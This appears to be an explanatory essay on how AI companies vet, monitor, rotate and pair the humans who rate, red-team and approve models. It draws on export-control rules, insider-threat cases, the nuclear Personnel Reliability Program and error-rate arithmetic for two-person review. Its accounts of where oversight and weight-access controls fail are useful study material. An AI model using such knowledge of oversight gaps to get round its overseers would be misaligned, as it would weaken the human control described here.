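In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. A partnership might include "assisting with personnel vetting". Intelligence agencies can check names against files that private employers are not allowed to see, but the memorandum does not promise any company this help.

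A week later, the same administration cut many foreign employees off from their work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

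Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Alfozan's arrest revived the argument. One reason for a ban is that a foreign government has more ways to put pressure on its own citizens, especially if their families still live there. But the industry depends on foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. In April 2026 a member of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset".

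A ban based on nationality would also weaken oversight. Suppose ten people can test a model for a rare and dangerous fault, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding it. Together they miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If the ban excludes four of them, the other six miss it about 12 per cent of the time.

Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do:

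- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for biological, nuclear or cyber dangers, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, contact with their governments and business ties there.
- The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, questions about their finances and continuing checks.

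This is better targeted than a ban because it focuses on conduct and access, but nationality still affects the decision. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A model's answer to a red-teamer's question about weapons could itself be controlled. Just Security accepts that companies may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons tests, since the government's policy is to refuse licences for the relevant military information.

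State law also complicates vetting. California employers that hire an outside firm to prepare certain reports on a job applicant must get the applicant's written consent, disclose what the inquiry covers and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

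The government could solve this by keeping the sensitive information and giving the company only a recommendation. But then neither the applicant nor the company would see the file, so the applicant could not correct a mistake in it. The government also buys AI systems and has its own reasons to prefer some testers to others. An independent appeal, heard by someone cleared to read the file, would reduce both problems.

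### Limits and monitoring during the job

OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed logs among its protections for the weights of unreleased models. Its May 2026 governance framework also mentions controls for "personnel risks". In May 2025, Anthropic introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards.

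The ASL-3 security standard of that time nevertheless excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning roughly people who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the exclusion may no longer apply. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework linked the security of some models to levels defined by the research organisation RAND. RAND designed the third of its five levels to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

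Protecting a model's weights does not restrict people who only need to use the model. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 never had its weights, so requiring two people to authorise copying the weights would not have stopped them. Raters and red-teamers need separate limits on which models they can use, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

Companies can also limit physical access. Constantin reports that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta staff outside the company's Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers keep out curious colleagues but not people who work in the restricted areas.

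Under the European Code, signatories must authorise each person who needs access to unreleased parameters and review those authorisations at least every six months. If reviews are exactly six months apart, people will keep access for an average of three months after they stop needing it. Such reviews would help in a case like that of Jasmine Wang, who said OpenAI's IT department left her with access to an executive's email after she had asked to give it up. They would have done less against Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files for 19 months. Three reviews could have taken place in that time, but he would have kept his access each time because he still needed it for his job.

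Catching someone like Ding requires monitoring what people do with their access. The Code also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check that defences against insiders work, but it doesn't define the test. A company might send staff a fake offer of money for a confidential file and see who reports it, much as it uses golden questions to find careless raters. This test would show how a person reacts to a crude offer from a stranger, which may differ from how they would react to a friend who says they are in trouble and asks for the file.

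### Software that watches raters

Mercor monitors its raters more closely than many employers monitor office workers. 凤凰网 describes software called Insightful that records raters' time to the second and tracks what they do on their computers. If a worker stops typing for several minutes, a message appears to check whether they are still working. Mercor may dock their pay for time the software classes as unproductive. Data companies say they use such software to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI.

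One worker, whom the article calls Chris, began switching the software off while he read instructions to shorten his recorded time. When a task still took too long, he stopped the timer and finished it unpaid. If enough people do this, the recorded times will be shorter than the work really takes, and managers may set even shorter limits.

Another worker had to write requests that would defeat an AI model. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which gave her a reason to cheat. She switched off Insightful, the software that was supposed to prevent cheating, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests harder. She then used another chatbot to check whether the result sounded as if AI had written it.

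These two accounts come from workers who had reasons to complain, so they do not show how often monitoring fails. They do suggest that a company should check the quality of the work instead of relying on keystrokes and hours, because a good rater has to spend time reading without typing.

### Fixed terms and rotation

An approver may become too close to the colleagues who build the product without breaking any rules, so monitoring for violations may not catch the problem. One remedy is to limit how long anyone holds the job. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the company expects to rotate the chair. Leaders appoint the members and may reappoint them, which the framework says is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives.

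A fixed term is meant to make overseers less dependent on the people they oversee. A one-year term that leaders can renew may do the opposite, because a member who wants to stay has to satisfy those leaders every year. The leaders can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Members would be more independent if the board's safety committee chose them for a single, longer term with no reappointment.

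These rules may have changed. In its May governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks. By August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A company loses expertise when it rotates reviewers. Suppose a new reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults in the first six months and 10 per cent after that. Reviewers would miss an average of 15 per cent over a one-year term, just under 12 per cent over three years and 11 per cent over five, so a three-year term would provide most of the benefit of experience. A company can reduce the loss further by staggering terms, so that newcomers always work beside someone who knows why an earlier group insisted on a safeguard.

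Rotation can interrupt a cosy relationship between an overseer and the people they oversee, but it does little if the next overseer has the same reason to please those people. This was the case in Gujarat, where pollution auditors could serve a plant for only three years in a row.

Raters often change projects. Workers told 凤凰网 that Mercor, for example, removed people who could not meet rising demands and replaced them with new recruits. This turnover may make it harder for raters to collude, but it also removes people just as they learn the task.

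### What each group faces

The table below draws on available accounts of different companies at different times, so it does not describe any single company's system. "Unclear" marks points that are not clear from these accounts, though a company may have a rule that it keeps private or sets out elsewhere.

| Measure | Raters | Red-teamers | Monitors of AI agents | Approvers and their advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
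| Identity checks | AI interview on camera (Mercor) | Left to vendors for contractors (Anthropic, until April 2026) | General staff vetting (Anthropic) | General staff vetting (Anthropic) |
| Background checks | Before a first project (Mercor) | Under the EU Code, if they could reach unreleased parameters | Same rule | Same rule |
| Conflicts of interest | Client's name withheld (Mercor) | A selection criterion (OpenAI, 2023) | Unclear | Not in the advisory group's membership rules (OpenAI, 2025) |
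| Access limits | Failed for some contractors (Anthropic, April 2026) | Same failure | Several people must approve access to weights (OpenAI) | Same rule |
| Monitoring | Software records activity (Mercor) | Logging of suspicious requests was off (Anthropic, until April 2026) | Insider-risk monitoring of staff (Anthropic) | Board can review decisions (OpenAI) |
| Rotation | Removal from projects, no fixed term described (Mercor) | Invited project by project (OpenAI) | Unclear | One-year terms, renewable (OpenAI, 2025) |

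Monitoring seems most intrusive for raters, even though each rater usually has little influence on the finished model and approvers have far more. OpenAI's board can review approvers' decisions, but reviewing a decision is different from recording how long they spent on the evidence or testing whether they would notice a fault in it. A company could test approvers with planted faults too, for example by adding a serious but invented test failure to a practice report and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

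### When two people must agree

A company can depend less on any one reviewer by requiring two approvals. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent of faulty models, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of faulty models will get both approvals ($0.1 \times 0.1$).

Colleagues rarely make fully independent mistakes, because they read the same report, attend the same meetings and want the same launch to succeed. Let $e$ be each person's error rate and $s$ the share of errors that have a common cause and so affect both people. The chance that both approve a faulty model is then approximately

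$$se + \big((1-s)e\big)^2.$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faulty models. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same faulty model 1 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the errors have a common cause, the figure rises to $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.08^2$, or about 2.6 per cent. The pair still misses far fewer faulty models than one reviewer would, but more than twice as many as it would if the errors were independent.

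| Share of errors with a common cause | Two reviewers both wrong | Three reviewers all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A third reviewer helps greatly when reviewers' errors are independent, but hardly at all when half of the errors have a common cause. If 20 per cent have a common cause, a company would gain more by halving those shared errors than by adding a third person. To halve them, it could choose two reviewers with different training and different managers, and have each write down a verdict before hearing the other's. Anthropic's two approvers in 2025, both co-founders, probably shared many sources of error.

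Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. If two reviewers each approve 30 per cent of faulty models instead of 10, both will approve a faulty model 9 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. The company would then be paying two people to do barely better than one careful reviewer, who would approve 10 per cent.

Requiring two approvals also blocks more good models. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, the pair will block 19 per cent. Laux argues that combining two people's opinions almost never improves a judgement, and that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification should require a third person if its purpose is competence. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, the company would approve 2.8 per cent of faulty models and reject 2.8 per cent of good ones.

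A majority of three is therefore better when releasing a faulty model and delaying a good one would do about equal harm, as they might for an ordinary product update. Requiring both of two reviewers to approve makes sense when releasing a faulty model would do far more harm. It also protects better against bribery, since one honest reviewer can stop the release.

### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

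The US military has decades of experience with people whose mistakes or disloyalty could be catastrophic. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers those who handle, guard or could launch nuclear weapons. Before certifying someone, officials interview them and review their security investigation, medical history, past conduct and competence at the job. Supervisors then keep evaluating them, and drug tests continue. Certified people must also report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

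The military removes people from this work quite often. It decertified 5,128 people in 1975, about 4 per cent of the roughly 120,000 in the programme, according to military figures that the physician Herbert Abrams published in 1991. Drug abuse accounted for 1,970 cases and physical or mental conditions for 1,219. Others involved negligence, alcohol, court-martial convictions or contempt for the law or authority. At the same rate, a company with 1,000 overseers would remove about 43 a year.

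The programme mainly found people who were temporarily or permanently unfit for unusually dangerous work, which is useful in itself. Few of them were spies or saboteurs. The removal rate doesn't show how many unreliable people the checks missed, but it suggests that a company that never takes anyone off sensitive work for fitness reasons should ask whether its supervisors are really looking for problems.

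Screening cannot stop individually reliable people from picking up the same bad habit, as some failures of the nuclear system show. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people should have noticed the warheads before take-off, but they skipped or rushed their checks. Requiring a second approval does not help when the second person skips or rushes the same checks as the first.

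In 2014, while investigating suspected drug use, the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana had shared answers to their proficiency tests or known that others did. The officers needed 90 per cent to pass, but commanders considered the scores when deciding promotions, so many felt they needed a perfect score. AI companies that rank reviewers by their scores on planted faults could create the same temptation. Using a pass mark instead, with extra training for those who fail, would give reviewers less reason to share answers.

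Drug tests also missed a group of airmen at a nuclear missile base in Wyoming who used LSD in 2015 and 2016. The military had stopped routinely testing for that drug years earlier because so few results were positive. Screening can therefore make a danger seem to have disappeared when the programme has stopped testing for it.

AI companies could easily copy the nuclear weapons rule that two authorised people must be present around a weapon, each knowing enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. Under that standard, a manager who cannot follow a safety report would not count as the second approver.

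Other parts of the nuclear programme would work badly at AI companies. Nuclear crews follow fixed procedures, so a colleague can spot a wrong step, but approving an AI model often requires a judgement on which careful people disagree. The military can demand medical records that a private employer could not lawfully or decently request from a freelance rater. The programme also values obedience, and an AI company that removed people for contempt for authority might lose the red-teamers most willing to tell a chief executive that a model isn't ready.

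### Laux's six principles

Laux starts from democratic institutions rather than military screening. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and juries all assume that people in power may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve principles to six for human oversight of AI. He wrote them mainly for public bodies but thinks they may also be useful in private companies.

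| Principle | What it means for oversight | How an AI company might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Those who rely on human oversight should show that the overseers are competent | Measure how many planted faults reviewers catch |
| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve for limited periods | Change auditors and advisory group members on a fixed schedule |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Require two approvals or a majority of three |
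| Limited powers | Institutions check one another | Separate those who assess a model from those who sell it |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can challenge decisions, and careless overseers face consequences | Let affected people appeal, and let investigators trace each approval |
| Transparency | The public can learn how oversight works and whether it is real | Publish the rules and the results of tests on overseers |

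Two principles, limited terms and collective decisions, deal most directly with corrupt overseers. Laux recommends rotating auditors to prevent capture, but newcomers need time to acquire skill, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He supports collective decisions with the criminologist John Braithwaite's point that a jury of twelve reflects distrust of any single juror. Groups can also reason better than individuals if their members have different experience. But discussion can push a group to extremes or spread one member's mistake, so its voting rules matter.

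Under Laux's principle of "limited competence of institutions", no overseer should accumulate too much authority. "Competence" here refers to powers rather than skill. He would like several oversight bodies with similar technical ability to check one another, perhaps in competition. Otherwise everyone may defer to the one organisation that understands the technology. This is a danger in AI because few evaluators can test the most advanced models.

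The European Code applies a similar idea inside companies. Signatories should assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or independent body, and make executives who run research or products responsible for managing those risks. At least one other executive, who does not run either, should support and monitor that work. A fourth party, such as the head of internal audit, should report on whether the whole system is adequate. Smaller companies can follow simpler rules. This separation goes further than giving an advisory group its own name and members, as OpenAI does, because it also prevents one executive from both running a product and monitoring its risks.

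Justification may be the most useful principle for AI companies, because it would have them measure how well reviewers work instead of assuming it. Laux cites Ben Green's proposal that public bodies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Companies can readily measure whether reviewers catch a planted coding error, but it is much harder to measure how well overseers protect fairness or human rights, because people disagree about the right outcome. Laux also warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty.

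Laux expects all six principles to improve overseers' incentives where they apply, but he is less sure that they improve competence, since rotation can reduce it and groups can magnify errors. He did not test the principles in an experiment, though the Gujarat study gives some support to the general approach.

### Privacy, discrimination and dissent

Every measure that might catch a bad overseer also affects many honest ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants intend to do harm, and a background check flags half of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag five dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones. Because more than 97 per cent of those flagged would be harmless, the company should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. Even if it rejected everyone flagged, it could still hire the other five dangerous applicants.

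Discrimination makes this worse. Investigators might, for example, wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest applicants from one country and 10 per cent from another. Almost any check for foreign influence will make people who have family abroad or travel often look riskier. Just Security's proposal reduces this problem by basing the depth of each check on what the job allows someone to do. Someone who rates recipes shouldn't have to explain every visit to relatives abroad.

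Monitoring harms privacy most when a company collects information it doesn't need. A log of who opened a model's weights covers a specific and dangerous act. Software that records everything a rater does on a computer at home also captures any banking, medical appointments and private messages the rater handles on it. The access log is easier to defend and probably more useful, because investigators have less irrelevant material to search.

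Monitoring can also discourage people from objecting. An insider-risk team that looks for unusual contact with outsiders will notice an employee who sends secrets to a competitor, but it may also notice one who asks METR for advice about a dangerous model. If ten employees know about a fault and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear of surveillance halves each person's chance of reporting, that falls to 65 per cent.

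Whistleblower laws reduce this fear only for the people and disclosures they cover. The European Code's signs of a healthy culture include active reporting channels and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. A company could run such a survey before and after it introduces new monitoring. The results would show whether the monitoring had made staff less willing to speak, even if no one had complained openly.

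An insider-risk team that answers only to the chief executive can investigate a junior researcher much more easily than it can investigate the chief executive. Leaders could also use the team to find out who has been criticising them. The team would be harder to misuse if a board committee could see which employees it investigated and why, and if the team needed permission from someone outside management before reading the messages of anyone who had raised a safety concern.
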